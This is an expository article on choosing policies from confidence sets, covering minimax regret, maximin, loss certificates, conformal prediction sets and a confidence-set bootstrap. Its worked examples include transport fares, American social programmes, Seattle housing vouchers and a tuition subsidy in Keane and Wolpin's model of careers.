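$$\text{adopt: } \max(0,\, h - \hat\tau), \qquad \text{withhold: } h + \hat\tau.$$

The regret from withholding is larger for every value of $h$. Lim and Park derive this, and Andrews and Chen make the same point about two-sided intervals at any level.

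| Confidence level | Interval | Maximin | Regret if adopted | Regret if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 to 1.54 | Adopt | 0 | 1.54 |
| 75% | 0.08 to 1.92 | Adopt | 0 | 1.92 |
| 80% | −0.03 to 2.03 | Withhold | 0.03 | 2.03 |
| 95% | −0.57 to 2.57 | Withhold | 0.57 | 2.57 |
| 99% | −1.06 to 3.06 | Withhold | 1.06 | 3.06 |

So a planner who minimises maximum regret adopts the programme at every confidence level, just as someone who looked only at the estimate would. In a randomised trial of two treatments, choosing by the estimate is called the empirical success rule. The interval puts an upper limit on the regret, 0.57 at the 95 percent level, but doesn't affect the choice.

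A maximin planner gets a different assurance. Cheng (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*, compares planners who take the worst case over a set updated by data with planners who ignore the data. In choices between an uncertain option and a sure one, using the data never leads to a worse result, provided, in essence, that the updated set contains the truth. In the case of the programme, if the interval contains the true effect and lies above zero, adopting is better than withholding. If the interval includes harm, the maximin planner stays with the sure option, which is to withhold.

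Cheng found no such guarantee for choices in general. Suppose plan X yields 1, 1 or 5 in three states and plan Y yields 0, 2 or 2. Without data, a maximin planner picks X, whose worst result is 1. If the data correctly rule out the first state, the worst results become 1 for X and 2 for Y, and the planner switches to Y. But if the third state is the true one, the switch lowers the yield from 5 to 2, even though the data were correct.

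### When the set changes the choice

In the yes-or-no example, the interval is irrelevant to a planner who minimises maximum regret because there are only two options, the planner must adopt one of them in full, welfare rises in proportion to the effect, and the interval is centred on the estimate. If any of these conditions fails, the set can matter.

If the planner can offer the programme to part of the population, maximum regret is smallest when 82 percent of people receive it, the share at which the two largest regrets are equal. With the 99 percent interval the share falls to 74 percent, and with the 75 percent interval everyone receives the programme. The share therefore depends on the confidence level, even though the estimate is the same.

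Eisenhauer and colleagues' policies don't meet the proportionality condition, because policy 1's results curve upward. The Utah records don't meet the centring condition, which is why assuming random sentencing reversed the policy there. Sets that come from missing outcomes often lie to one side of the estimate an analyst would get by assuming that the missing outcomes pose no problem.

With more than two options, differences in precision can also matter. Suppose a city has estimated an interval for the gain from each of three transport plans in separate studies, so any combination of values within the intervals is possible.

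| Plan | Estimated gain | Interval | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 to 18 | 9 | 14.5 |
| B | 9 | 7 to 11 | 11 | 11 |
| C | 8.5 | 0.5 to 16.5 | – | 17.5 |

If only A and B are available, a city that minimises maximum regret chooses A, the plan with the higher estimate. Adding C changes the choice to B, although nobody would choose C, because A might now fall far short of C as well as B, while B's largest shortfall, against A, stays the same. Lim and Park note that minimax regret is well known for letting an unchosen option affect the choice among the others. Some readers will regard this as a defect in the criterion, and a city should at least check whether its list includes plans it would never adopt.

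A maximin planner chooses B in either case because its lower end is highest. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, develop this approach into a general rule. If $\hat V(c)$ is the estimated welfare of policy $c$ and $\hat\sigma(c)$ is its standard error, the planner solves

$$\max_{c \in C}\, \big[\hat V(c) - k\,\hat\sigma(c)\big].$$

Setting $k$ to 0 selects the policy with the highest estimate. With a larger $k$, the planner may accept a lower estimate in return for more precision, much as an investor accepts a lower expected return to reduce risk. Chernozhukov and colleagues choose $k$ so that all the lower bounds hold at once with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. The bound for the selected policy then remains valid even though the planner chose that policy because its bound was highest. They describe the method as a form of Manski's as-if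 optimization with set estimates.

They apply it to 14 American social programmes, using each programme's benefit per dollar of net government cost. The planner divides a budget among programmes for people aged 25 and under, and separately among programmes for older people. Choosing by the highest estimate would put the whole budget for each group into one programme. The new rule spreads the money across several programmes, which lowers the estimated benefit but makes the estimate more precise.

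Chernozhukov and colleagues also show that this can limit regret. When the planner follows the highest estimate, their bound on regret depends on the least precise estimate on the menu, since a very noisy estimate can be the highest by chance. With a large enough $k$, the bound depends instead on the most precisely estimated of the best policies. This helps most when some studies are much noisier than others. If the standard errors are all equal, subtracting a multiple of them doesn't change the ranking.

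### Sensitivity analysis, robust control and uncertainty sets

Several other methods consider a range of possibilities and are easy to confuse with as-if decisions over a set. In Eisenhauer and colleagues' example, an exercise like a sensitivity analysis would show that policy 2 is better if $\theta$ is 1.76 and policy 1 is better if it is 4.23. As Manski points out, such an analysis does not give the planner a rule for choosing between the policies, whereas an as-if decision does.

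Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control from engineering into macroeconomics. A researcher who worries that a model may be slightly wrong adds the models within some chosen distance of it. The planner then looks for a policy that performs well across all of them. Manski says the main difference from his own approach is the starting point, since he begins with every state the planner thinks possible.

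This can matter a lot if the original model is far from the truth. Suppose the city's analyst borrows the assumption that at least half of drivers would switch, but allows for shares as low as 45 percent. The neighbourhood still excludes the state in which only 20 percent switch, where free travel does the most harm. Manski accepts that the approaches coincide if the neighbourhood contains every state the planner takes seriously, but he finds that researchers often don't state in published articles whether it does.

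Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production and investment, call the range an uncertainty set. In robust optimisation, the planner specifies this set and chooses the plan whose worst result over it is best, which is the same calculation as maximin over a set estimate. However, an uncertainty set need not come from a sample, and the planner may choose its shape and size to make the computation manageable. It has a coverage probability only if someone constructs it to have one.

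Eisenhauer and colleagues combine the two traditions. Following data-driven work in operations research, they keep the parameter values that a hypothesis test does not reject, which gives the interval from 1.76 to 4.23. They then apply all the criteria to it, including minimax regret. They take this approach because checking each policy over one modest set is feasible, while searching over every decision rule and every possible sample would take too much computation. In the structural models they study, a computer may need several minutes to work out the consequences of one combination of parameter values, and estimation requires thousands of such solutions.

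## Turning coverage into a guarantee about the decision

Manski left open how well a planner does by acting on a confidence set. Andrews and Chen give the fullest answer so far, in a paper first circulated in February 2025 and revised in October 2026. In their approach, an analyst recommends a policy and reports an upper limit on the loss it could cause. They show that a confidence set always provides such a limit, and that analysts need not look beyond confidence sets to get the tightest possible one.

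### From a confidence set to a certificate

Let $L(c,s)$ be the loss from policy $c$ in state $s$. Loss can be regret, or it can be welfare with the sign reversed. After seeing the sample $\psi$, the analyst recommends a policy $c(\psi)$ and reports a number $R(\psi)$. That number is a certificate at the 95 percent level if

$$Q_s[\psi : L(c(\psi),s) \le R(\psi)] \ge 0.95 \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

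Whichever state is true, the loss stays within the reported limit in at least 95 percent of samples.

A confidence set with 95 percent coverage gives an upper limit on any policy's loss that holds in at least 95 percent of samples. To find the limit, the analyst calculates the policy's loss in every state in the set and takes the largest. If the set contains the true state, the policy's true loss is one of those calculated, so it can't exceed the limit. The policy with the lowest limit is the one a planner would choose by minimising maximum regret over the set if loss is regret, or by maximin over the set if loss is negative welfare.

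In the trial with ten bus passes, a planner who minimises maximum regret halves the fare if two to four of the ten drivers switch, and the certificate is then 3 million dollars a week. After any other result it is 0. If few drivers in the population would switch, the certificate fails when five or more of the ten do, which happens in 3.3 percent of samples. It fails in 1.1 percent of samples if half would switch and in 0.6 percent if most would. A certificate can hold even when the confidence set omits the true state. For example, if half of all drivers would switch but nine of the ten in the sample do, the set contains only "most", but free travel is still the best policy.

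In the yes-or-no decision, where the estimated effect was 1.0 with a standard error of 0.8, the planner adopts the programme with a regret certificate of 0.57. In general, if $\hat\tau$ is the estimated effect and $\hat\sigma$ its standard error, the 95 percent certificate is

$$\max(0,\; 1.96\,\hat\sigma - |\hat\tau|).$$

The maximum regret over the 95% confidence interval is zero when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With a significant estimate, the analyst can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the planner has chosen the better option. If the estimate is not significant, the analyst can't rule out some regret.

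If the planner measures loss by welfare instead, the analyst does better with a one-sided interval, which has only a lower end, 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. Here the lower end is −0.32, so the planner withholds the programme and neither gains nor loses. With an estimate of 1.5 it would be 0.18, and the planner would adopt the programme with a certified gain of at least 0.18. Andrews and Chen prove that no other valid 95 percent certificate does better in this problem, apart from contrived ones that report impossibly low losses. The proof requires a single unknown number for which higher is always better. It doesn't carry over to regret, because a planner can regret withholding a good programme as well as adopting a bad one.

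Certificates also work when the data leave the answer partly unidentified. In the bus survey with 100 answers, the 95 percent interval for the share of drivers who would switch ran from 29.5 to 62.5 percent, allowing for both missing answers and chance. Suppose free travel breaks even at 30 percent, and each percentage point above or below that changes its net benefit by the same amount. Measured in those points, the certified regret is at most 0.5 for free travel and 32.5 for keeping the fare. When loss depends on the true share, as it does here, point coverage is enough for the certificate.

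### Working backwards from a guarantee

Andrews and Chen prove that for any policy rule with a valid certificate, there is a confidence set such that the as-if decision over it has a certificate at least as tight in every sample. An analyst therefore cannot get a better guarantee by avoiding confidence sets.

To prove this, they turn the certificate back into a set. Suppose the analyst recommends $\tilde c(\psi)$ with certificate $\tilde R(\psi)$, by whatever method. Collect the states in which the recommended policy would respect the limit:

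$$\tilde S(\psi) = \{s \in S : L(\tilde c(\psi), s) \le \tilde R(\psi)\}.$$

The true state belongs to this set exactly when the certificate holds. The certificate holds in at least 95 percent of samples, so the set is a 95 percent confidence set. The recommended policy loses at most $\tilde R(\psi)$ in every state in the set. The policy with the smallest worst loss over the set therefore has a worst loss of at most $\tilde R(\psi)$, and possibly less.

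The rule based on the point estimate makes travel free if at least four of the ten drivers switch, and it illustrates how the improvement arises. An analyst using this rule could attach the regret certificates in the third column below, in millions of dollars a week. The certificate after four switchers has to be large because, when few drivers would switch, four still switch in 9 percent of samples, and free travel then costs $6 million a week.

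| Drivers who switch | Policy from the point estimate | Its certificate | States within the limit | As-if policy | New certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Keep the fare | 0 | Few | Keep the fare | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | Keep the fare | 5 | Few, half | Halve the fare | 3 |
| 4 | Free travel | 6 | All three | Halve the fare | 4 |
| 5 or more | Free travel | 0 | Half, most | Free travel | 0 |

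The new certificates are never larger and sometimes smaller. But the new policies are the same as those from minimising regret over the original 95 percent set, and their maximum regret over repeated samples is 1.97 million, compared with 0.86 million for the point estimate. A planner who follows Wald should keep the original rule, even though its certificates are weaker.

Wald's approach averages the loss over all samples, while a certificate limits the loss in most samples, regardless of its size in the rest. Andrews and Chen's theorem therefore supports acting on confidence sets for planners who want a limit on the loss that they can rely on after seeing the data. The theorem doesn't resolve Manski's complaint that the 5 percent convention doesn't account for how much harm each error does.

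### Picking the policy with the best guarantee

The theorem does rule out the common practice of estimating the welfare of many policies, recommending the one with the highest estimate, and then attaching a lower bound. That estimate is probably too high, because an analyst is more likely to pick a policy whose estimate is inflated by chance. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey 2024) calls this the winner's curse and develops estimates and intervals that correct for it.

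A simpler correction is to use lower bounds that hold for all the policies at once, like those of Chernozhukov and colleagues. But an analyst who has these bounds can follow their rule and recommend the policy with the highest one. That bound then serves as the policy's certificate, and it guarantees at least as much as the bound for any other policy.

Their application to American social programmes shows how much difference this can make. The figures below are benefits per dollar of net government cost. The last column gives the benefit the analyst can certify at the 95 percent level.

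| Beneficiaries | Rule | Where the budget goes | Estimate | Standard error | Certified benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | Highest estimate | Holistic Wrap-around Services | 1.39 | 1.11 | −2.14 |
| Over 25 | Highest lower bound | 97% Medicaid for single adults, 3% job training | 1.17 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 25 and under | Highest estimate | Head Start (preschool) | 1.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 25 and under | Highest lower bound | About half Head Start, half Wisconsin Scholars Grant (college aid) | 1.64 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

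For the older group, giving up 22 cents of estimated benefit per dollar raises the certified benefit by more than three dollars. The bounds lie about three standard errors below the estimates, further than usual, because they must hold for every possible division of the budget. For the younger group, both high estimates are imprecise, so the rule divides the money between those two programmes instead of moving it to programmes with precise estimates but much lower returns.

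The choice between the two rules is harder for the younger group. Splitting the budget gives up 20 cents of estimated benefit per dollar to gain 28 cents of certified benefit, and a government that runs hundreds of programmes might prefer the higher average. The certificates cover only sampling error. Chernozhukov and colleagues inferred the standard errors from published upper bounds and assumed that errors in different studies were independent. Other ways of forecasting lifetime earnings have produced larger estimates for early childhood education.

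Their theory applies when unlimited data would reveal each policy's welfare exactly. When welfare is only partially identified, they suggest maximising a lower confidence bound built with methods for such cases, but leave a full study of this to later work.

Andrews and Chen apply similar methods to language models, using user ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard, to decide which model should answer a query. Most methods selected the same model. In one comparison that took price into account, the methods that choose by the lower bound selected a model with a precisely estimated score over one with a higher but noisier score.

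### A planner with a safe alternative

Officials often can't check an analyst's calculations but can fall back on a policy they know well. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the planner has a safe default with a known loss of $C$. Andrews and Chen consider a planner who follows the analyst's recommendation only if the certificate is no larger than $C$. If certificates fail in at most a share $\alpha$ of samples, the planner's expected loss is at most

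$$C + \alpha(1-C).$$

When the planner follows the recommendation and the certificate holds, the loss is at most the certificate, which is at most $C$. When the certificate fails, the loss can be as high as 1, which is $1-C$ worse than the default. The certificate fails in at most a share $\alpha$ of samples, which gives the second term.

In the fare example, keeping the fare is a safe default because its welfare is 0 in every state. The other policies range from a gain of 10 million dollars a week to a loss of 6 million. On a loss scale where the largest gain is 0 and the largest loss is 1, keeping the fare has $C = 0.625$. With 95 percent certificates, the bound is $0.625 + 0.05 \times 0.375$, or about 0.644. In dollars, the city's expected loss is at most 0.3 million a week, which is 5 percent of 6 million. With the confidence sets for the ten drivers, the city would leave the default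 only if five or more of them switched, and its largest expected loss would be about 0.2 million a week. With 99 percent certificates, the bound would fall to 0.06 million a week.

A planner who cared only about the worst case would always choose the default, which can't do worse than $C$. Andrews and Chen therefore also study a planner who balances the worst case against personal beliefs, and who expects larger losses when certificates are larger. Unless this planner distrusts the analyst too much ever to follow the advice, the planner should always follow it when the certificate is at most $C$. When the certificate is somewhat above $C$, the planner should follow the advice with a probability that falls as the certificate rises. The planner should ignore the advice once the certificate is high enough that the planner's own beliefs favour the default.

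This assumes that the certificates are valid, which the planner may be unable to verify. Andrews and Chen suggest that, when losses are measured in money, the analyst could sell insurance that pays a dollar if the loss exceeds the certificate, for a premium of 5 cents. The planner could buy any amount before anyone saw the data. An analyst whose certificates hold in 95 percent of samples wouldn't lose money on average, so a refusal to sell would be a reason to doubt the certificates.

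### Housing vouchers in Seattle

Creating Moves to Opportunity, an experiment in the Seattle area, helped low-income families with housing vouchers move to neighbourhoods that seemed good for their children's prospects. Its designers used estimates from the Opportunity Atlas, a national database on upward mobility, to recommend roughly the top third of census tracts (small statistical areas). The estimates were noisy, so some of the recommended tracts may have ranked high by luck.

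Two analyses of the 397 tracts in Seattle and King County seemed to conflict. *Inference on Winners* found that average mobility was significantly higher in the recommended tracts than in the tracts where voucher holders lived. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, studied how reliable the ranking itself is. They found it fairly reliable for the 50 most populous commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) but much less informative for census tracts. In King County, they could not confidently exclude any tract from the top third or from the bottom third, so even the tract with the highest estimate might not belong in the top third.

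Andrews and Chen show that both results are right, because they rest on different assumptions about where families move. Averages over many tracts are much more precise than the estimate for any one tract. If families spread evenly over the recommended tracts, the errors largely cancel and the average gain is fairly certain. If every family moved from the best of the other tracts to the worst of the recommended ones, the programme might do no good.

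They then calculated what an analyst could certify between these extremes. They assumed that families spread over at least a fraction $\rho$ of the 132 recommended tracts and, within this limit, made the choices that produced the smallest gain. For the tracts that families left, they used either the places where voucher holders with children lived in 2018 or, more pessimistically, the best of the tracts the programme did not recommend, again spread over at least a fraction $\rho$ of them.

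With the actual starting points and an even spread, the certified gain was 4.0 percentiles in the national ranking of adult incomes, close to the 3.8 from the earlier analysis. Andrews and Chen could certify some gain as long as $\rho$ was at least 0.45, which corresponds to families spreading over about 60 of the 132 tracts. With the pessimistic starting points, $\rho$ had to be at least 0.8, which corresponds to about 106 tracts. At $\rho = 0.5$, the certified gain was 0.4 percentiles with the actual starting points and −4.6 with the pessimistic ones.

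Families who received help in the experiment moved to 46 of the recommended tracts, which puts $\rho$ at no more than about 0.35. At that value the certificate was slightly negative, even with the actual starting points. The data therefore can't rule out that the recommendations did no good if families ended up in the worst of the recommended tracts. That is a demanding standard, since families had no reason to look for the worst tracts, though lower rents might have drawn them to weaker ones. King County was also a hard case, since an analyst could certify a gain at lower values of $\rho$ in most of the 50 largest commuting zones.

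*Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) examines which tracts, in a larger Seattle group, an analyst would place in the top third if they had the same noisy estimates but knew exactly how mobility varied across tracts in general. It finds that 80 tracts clearly belong on that list and 399 clearly do not. This result is more hopeful than Mogstad and colleagues', but it concerns the best use of imperfect estimates, so a tract on the list could still have low mobility.

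### Guarantees for individual predictions

Machine learning researchers independently reached a similar theorem, slightly earlier, for decisions about individual cases. A doctor may have a computer's prediction of a patient's illness but must treat the patient before anyone knows whether the prediction is correct. Conformal prediction uses past cases to turn such predictions into prediction sets, which are lists of possible illnesses that include the right one for, say, 95 percent of new patients.

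Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study a doctor who wants a level of benefit that each patient will reach with high probability. They prove that a doctor who knows only the prediction sets and their coverage should choose the treatment with the best worst-case result over the set. They also prove that, with well-designed prediction sets, the doctor can offer an average guarantee as high as the best one possible with full knowledge of the probabilities.

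A well-designed set takes account of the treatments. Suppose a patient has a 90 percent chance of having illness A and a 5 percent chance each of having B or C. A treatment is worth 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C. The sets "A or B" and "A or C" both include the right illness 95 percent of the time, but the treatment's guaranteed benefit is 8 with "A or B" and 0 with "A or C". In experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, Kiyani and colleagues' method gave higher benefits than existing methods at the same level of safety.

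The 95 percent means different things in the two theorems. Andrews and Chen hold the true state fixed and require the guarantee for every state in the state space, while Kiyani and colleagues average over new patients. A rule that is always right for half the patients and right 90 percent of the time for the other half meets their requirement. Their best sets use this freedom to give more coverage to patients for whom it has little downside. Someone in the less protected half might object, and Kiyani and colleagues explain how to require the same coverage within each of several groups chosen in advance.

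*Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) cites both theorems and also uses the largest loss over a prediction set to guide decisions. Planners can use this parallel mainly when they make many similar decisions, such as which families to offer a service. A city that sets one fare has no series of new cases to average over.

### Which certificate to trust

Andrews and Chen's theorem applies to every valid confidence set but doesn't show which is best. Often neither of two certificates is better overall, because each is tighter in some samples. In the housing application, they tried one set that treated all tracts alike and another that penalised noisy estimates, and the two led to different lists of tracts. For the median of the 50 largest commuting zones, with actual starting points and $\rho = 0.5$, the certified gains were 4.5 and 4.0 percentiles. An analyst could compare several sets in advance,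 but comparing them on the real data and reporting the tightest certificate would invalidate the 95 percent guarantee.

A worthless certificate can also be valid. An analyst could ignore the data, recommend any policy, and report the largest possible loss in 95 percent of samples and zero in the other 5 percent. A planner with a safe default would then follow the recommendation only when the certificate was zero, which is when it was least likely to be true. The bound of $C + \alpha(1-C)$ would still hold, but the planner would have done better to ignore the analyst.

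Even a sensible certificate can mislead after some results. In the earlier example, a hundred cities each run the trial with ten drivers, and in 98 of those cities few drivers would switch. When five of the ten switch, the certified regret of free travel is zero, but in about nine out of ten trials with that result, free travel would cost the city 6 million dollars a week. A planner who suspects that few drivers would switch has to weigh that suspicion separately.

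The size of the loss when a certificate fails also matters. Suppose plan A loses at most 2 in the states within a 95 percent confidence set but could lose 100 outside it, while plan B loses at most 3 within the set and 5 outside. Plan A has the better certificate, but if the set omits the truth 5 percent of the time, its expected loss could be as high as 6.9, against 3.1 for plan B. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) extends Kiyani and colleagues' approach by adding the largest loss each action could cause, weighted by the probability that the set misses the truth.

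Andrews and Chen propose a different certificate, which requires the ratio of the actual loss to the reported limit to average no more than 1 over repeated samples, whichever state is true. A loss of 20 times the limit can then occur in at most 5 percent of samples, and a loss of 100 times the limit in at most 1 percent. A planner who leaves the safe default only when this limit is at most $C$ has an expected loss of at most $2C$, however large losses can get. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and $C = 0.01$, that bound is 0.02, while an ordinary 95 percent certificate gives about 0.06. With $C = 0.625$, as in the fare example, the ordinary certificate gives the better bound.

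## A tuition subsidy evaluated with a confidence set

A planner can easily act on a confidence set when a model has one unknown number, as in the example of two policies that tie at the point estimate. Eisenhauer and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 88 unknown numbers, to decide which young men a government should help with college tuition. They present this as Manski's suggestion, although he only raised the possibility.

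### Keane and Wolpin's model of young men's careers

In 1997 Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin published an influential model of how young men in the United States choose between school and work. Each year from age 16 to 65, a man picks one of five options: a blue-collar job, a white-collar job, the military, school or staying at home. Each option gives him an immediate payoff and changes his prospects. A year at school brings no wages but raises his later pay, and a year in a job adds experience.

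He looks ahead, so he chooses a plan that maximises

$$E\left[\sum_{t=16}^{65} \delta^{\,t-16}\, u(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is his choice at age $t$, and $s_t$ is his situation, including his schooling, his work experience and what he did the year before. The payoff at age $t$ is $u$, and $\delta$ measures his patience. According to the estimates, a payoff loses about 6 percent of its value for each year he has to wait.

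In simplified notation, the payoff from a year at school is

$$u_{\text{school}} = e_j - \tau_1 I[h \ge 12] - \tau_2 I[h \ge 16] - r\, I[\text{not at school last year}] + \epsilon,$$

where $h$ is the number of years of schooling he already has and $I[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So $\tau_1$ is the cost of studying beyond high school, $\tau_2$ is the extra cost of studying beyond college, $r$ is the cost of returning after a break, and $\epsilon$ is chance. The term $e_j$ depends on the man's type. Keane and Wolpin assumed that four types of men, with different aptitudes and tastes, already exist at age 16. A researcher can't see which type a man is.

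A computer solves the model backwards. At 65 there is no future to consider, so the best choice in each possible situation is the one with the highest immediate payoff. The computer then uses those results to find the best choices at 64, and so on down to 16.

Keane and Wolpin used data from a national survey of people born between 1957 and 1964, taking the records of white men who turned 16 between 1977 and 1981. The sample has 12,359 yearly observations, with 1,373 men at age 16 and only 256 at age 26. Because 26 is the oldest age observed, everything that happens between 27 and 65 has to come from the model.

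Eisenhauer and colleagues re-estimated the model from the same data by finding the 88 parameter values that make the recorded choices and wages most probable. Their results broadly agree with the original ones. Another year of schooling raises white-collar wages by about 6 percent and blue-collar wages by about 2 percent. They couldn't work out from the 1997 article exactly how the payoff from military service depends on age, so that part of their model differs. A confidence set for the parameters doesn't account for modelling choices like this one.

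To predict the effect of a $2,000 tuition subsidy, they lowered $\tau_1$ by that amount and simulated the lives of 10,000 men with and without the subsidy. At the point estimate, the subsidy adds 0.65 years of schooling on average. It raises the share of men who graduate from college by 13 percentage points and the share who finish high school by 4 points.

### Why Wald's analysis is out of reach

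In this model, a state of the world is a combination of 88 parameter values. To apply Wald's method, an analyst would have to simulate many surveys for each combination, estimate the model from each survey and see which subsidy each decision rule selects. Estimating the model even once is slow, and with only two possible values for each parameter, there would be $2^{88}$ combinations, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$.

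Eisenhauer and colleagues therefore estimate the model once, keep only parameter values near the estimate, and compare the subsidies across those values. They call this a compromise. It makes the calculation possible, but they can't tell how well the resulting choices would perform over repeated surveys.

Most work with such models uses only the point estimate. In a 2011 handbook chapter, Keane, Petra Todd and Wolpin wrote that they knew of no applied work that reported the distribution of policy predictions under uncertainty about the parameters. The 2022 version of the subsidy study repeats this and says it still seems true. The 2023 version limits the claim to non-Bayesian work and mentions an exception that a referee pointed out, a 1995 article in which Keane calculated standard errors for predictions from a simpler model of labour supply.

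The claim still looks too strong. In *Confidence Sets for Continuous and Discontinuous Functions of Parameters*, Woutersen and Ham (2015) cite published confidence intervals for the effects of untried policies, including a 2006 study of drug patents in India and a 2012 study of environmental regulation. But they found many studies that gave no interval for their simulated results, or gave one without explaining the calculation.

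### The confidence-set bootstrap

The analyst has to turn uncertainty about 88 parameters into uncertainty about one prediction. The usual method, the delta method, treats the prediction as a linear function of the parameters near their estimates and uses that function to convert the standard errors. This requires the prediction to vary smoothly with the parameters. In Keane and Wolpin's model, a subsidy can't reduce schooling, so the predicted effect can't fall below zero, and the relationship has a kink at zero.

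Many economists instead follow a method that Krinsky and Robb proposed in 1986. They draw thousands of parameter values from the estimated sampling distribution, calculate the prediction for each and discard the most extreme predictions at both ends. Woutersen and Ham show that the resulting interval can miss the true value every time. Suppose an analyst wants to know $\sqrt{|\mu|}$, where $\mu$ is an unknown mean whose true value is 0. Every draw gives a number above zero, so discarding the lowest 2.5 percent leaves an interval that excludes 0. In their more realistic simulation of how advertising changes demand for one of a firm's products, the 95 percent interval contained the true change only 36 percent of the time.

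They recommend discarding implausible parameter values instead of extreme predictions. The idea goes back to a 1973 textbook by C. R. Rao, and Woutersen and Ham supplied a proof that it works for predictions with kinks and jumps. Eisenhauer and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. Estimate the model once. This gives the estimates $\hat\theta$ and a matrix $\hat\Sigma$ that describes how large their sampling errors are and how the errors move together.
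2. Draw a set of parameter values $\theta_m$ at random from a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$ with covariance $\hat\Sigma$.
3. Measure how far the draw is from the estimate, taking all 88 parameters together, and keep it only if
$$(\theta_m - \hat\theta)'\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\theta_m - \hat\theta) \le \chi^2_{88}(0.90) \approx 105.4.$$
4. Solve the model with the parameter values that remain and record the predicted effect of the subsidy.
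5. Repeat this for 30,000 draws, and report the smallest and largest predicted effects as the 90 percent set.

The limit of 105.4 comes from the chi-squared distribution. If the estimates are normally distributed, they lie within this distance of the true parameter values in 90 percent of samples. A range that includes the prediction for every parameter value within the limit therefore contains the true effect in at least 90 percent of samples. The method requires only one estimation, and the draws can run in parallel on many computers.

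### The ranges and the rankings

For a subsidy open to everyone, the 90 percent confidence set for the increase in schooling runs from 0.15 to 1.10 years. One reason the range is so wide is uncertainty about how patient young men are. As patience rises, the predicted effect first grows, because men care more about the later benefits of education. It then shrinks, because very patient men would finish high school or college without the subsidy.

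Eisenhauer and colleagues then asked which of the four types a government should subsidise if it could choose only one. The last column of the table, calculated separately, gives the largest regret if every combination of values within the four ranges were possible.

| Type subsidised | Predicted gain in years | 90% set | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Lowest of the four | 0.18–0.75 | 1.12 |
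| Type 2 | 0.81 | 0.17–1.30 | 1.03 |
| Type 3 | Third highest | 0–1.20 | 1.30 |
| Type 4 | 0.75 | 0–1.18 | 1.30 |

Type 1 men average more than 16 years of schooling, and nearly all of them enrol in college. The subsidy can't raise their schooling much, but many are partway through college when they receive it, so some gain is fairly reliable. Type 3 men average about 12 years, and the subsidy could raise that a lot or not at all.

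A planner who relies on the point estimates subsidises Type 2 and ranks Type 1 last. Averaging over the set with equal weights gives the same order. Type 1 moves up under minimax regret, and the regrets in the table put it second. The study's own regrets may differ, because they compare the four types at the same parameter values. Under maximin Type 1 comes first, because its worst result is 0.18 and Type 2's is 0.17.

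The study shows that the choice of criterion can reorder real policy options, but the maximin result is fragile. It rests on a difference of a hundredth of a year, or about two days of school. If the reasoning in the next section is right, a new set of 30,000 draws would typically move the lower end for Type 2 by about 0.05 years, which could easily reverse the order.

The ranking is also an incomplete guide to policy because it counts only years of schooling and leaves out what the subsidy costs. Type 1 men mostly go to college anyway, so much of the money would pay for education they would have had without it. A government would also need a way to recognise the types, which the survey doesn't record.

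Some parameter values inside the set fit the survey poorly. Nearly all those that predict a gain of more than 0.8 years fit well, but below 0.3 years the fit worsens steadily as the predicted gain falls. The lowest predicted gains for the general subsidy therefore come from the least convincing parameter values. Eisenhauer and colleagues suggest that a planner could drop parameter values whose fit falls below some threshold, but they didn't rank the four types again with this filter. The planner would also have to choose the threshold as well as a confidence level.

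### How far out the extremes lie

Eisenhauer and colleagues point out that the ranking depends on the confidence level, and advise planners to check nearby levels. A planner who fears bad outcomes would choose a higher level, which gives a larger set. By a simple calculation, the level seems to matter less than it should, because the 30,000 draws don't come close to filling the set.

Suppose the prediction is roughly linear in the parameters and has a standard error $\sigma$. An ordinary 90 percent interval extends $1.645\,\sigma$ on each side of the estimate. Over the full set of parameter values that step 3 allows, the prediction can move by as much as

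$$\sqrt{\chi^2_{88}(0.90)}\;\sigma \approx 10.3\,\sigma.$$

But the predictions from random draws follow a normal distribution with standard error $\sigma$, so the most extreme of 30,000 draws is typically only about $4\,\sigma$ from the centre. Most draws lie far from the estimate when all 88 parameters are considered together, but in random directions that almost never match the one that changes the prediction most. An analyst would need more than $10^{23}$ draws to expect one whose prediction was $10\,\sigma$ from the centre.

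The published range is therefore probably much wider than an ordinary interval for one prediction and much narrower than the set it is meant to approximate. It also widens with the number of draws. At the 90 percent level, the extremes would lie about $3.1\,\sigma$ out with a thousand draws and $4.7\,\sigma$ with a million. With 30,000 draws, raising the confidence level from 50 to 99 percent would move them only from about $3.6\,\sigma$ to $4.1\,\sigma$, whereas an ordinary interval would nearly quadruple in width.

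This affects the choice between Types 1 and 2. The next table assumes that the published endpoints lie $4\,\sigma$ from the point estimates, that Type 1's estimate is the midpoint of its range, and that effects cannot be negative.

| Distance from the estimate | General subsidy | Lowest gain, Type 1 | Lowest gain, Type 2 | Better under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 standard errors (ordinary interval) | 0.44–0.84 | 0.35 | 0.55 | Type 2 |
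| 4 standard errors (as published) | 0.15–1.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | Type 1 |
| 10.3 standard errors (full set) | 0–1.8 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

On these assumptions, Type 1 has the higher worst gain only at distances between about 3.9 and 6.5 standard errors. The extremes of 30,000 draws lie just inside that range, and the extremes of a million draws would also lie inside it, but with a thousand draws Type 2 would have the higher worst gain. If the planner could search the full set, the worst gain would be zero for every type, so maximin would give no reason to prefer one type to another.

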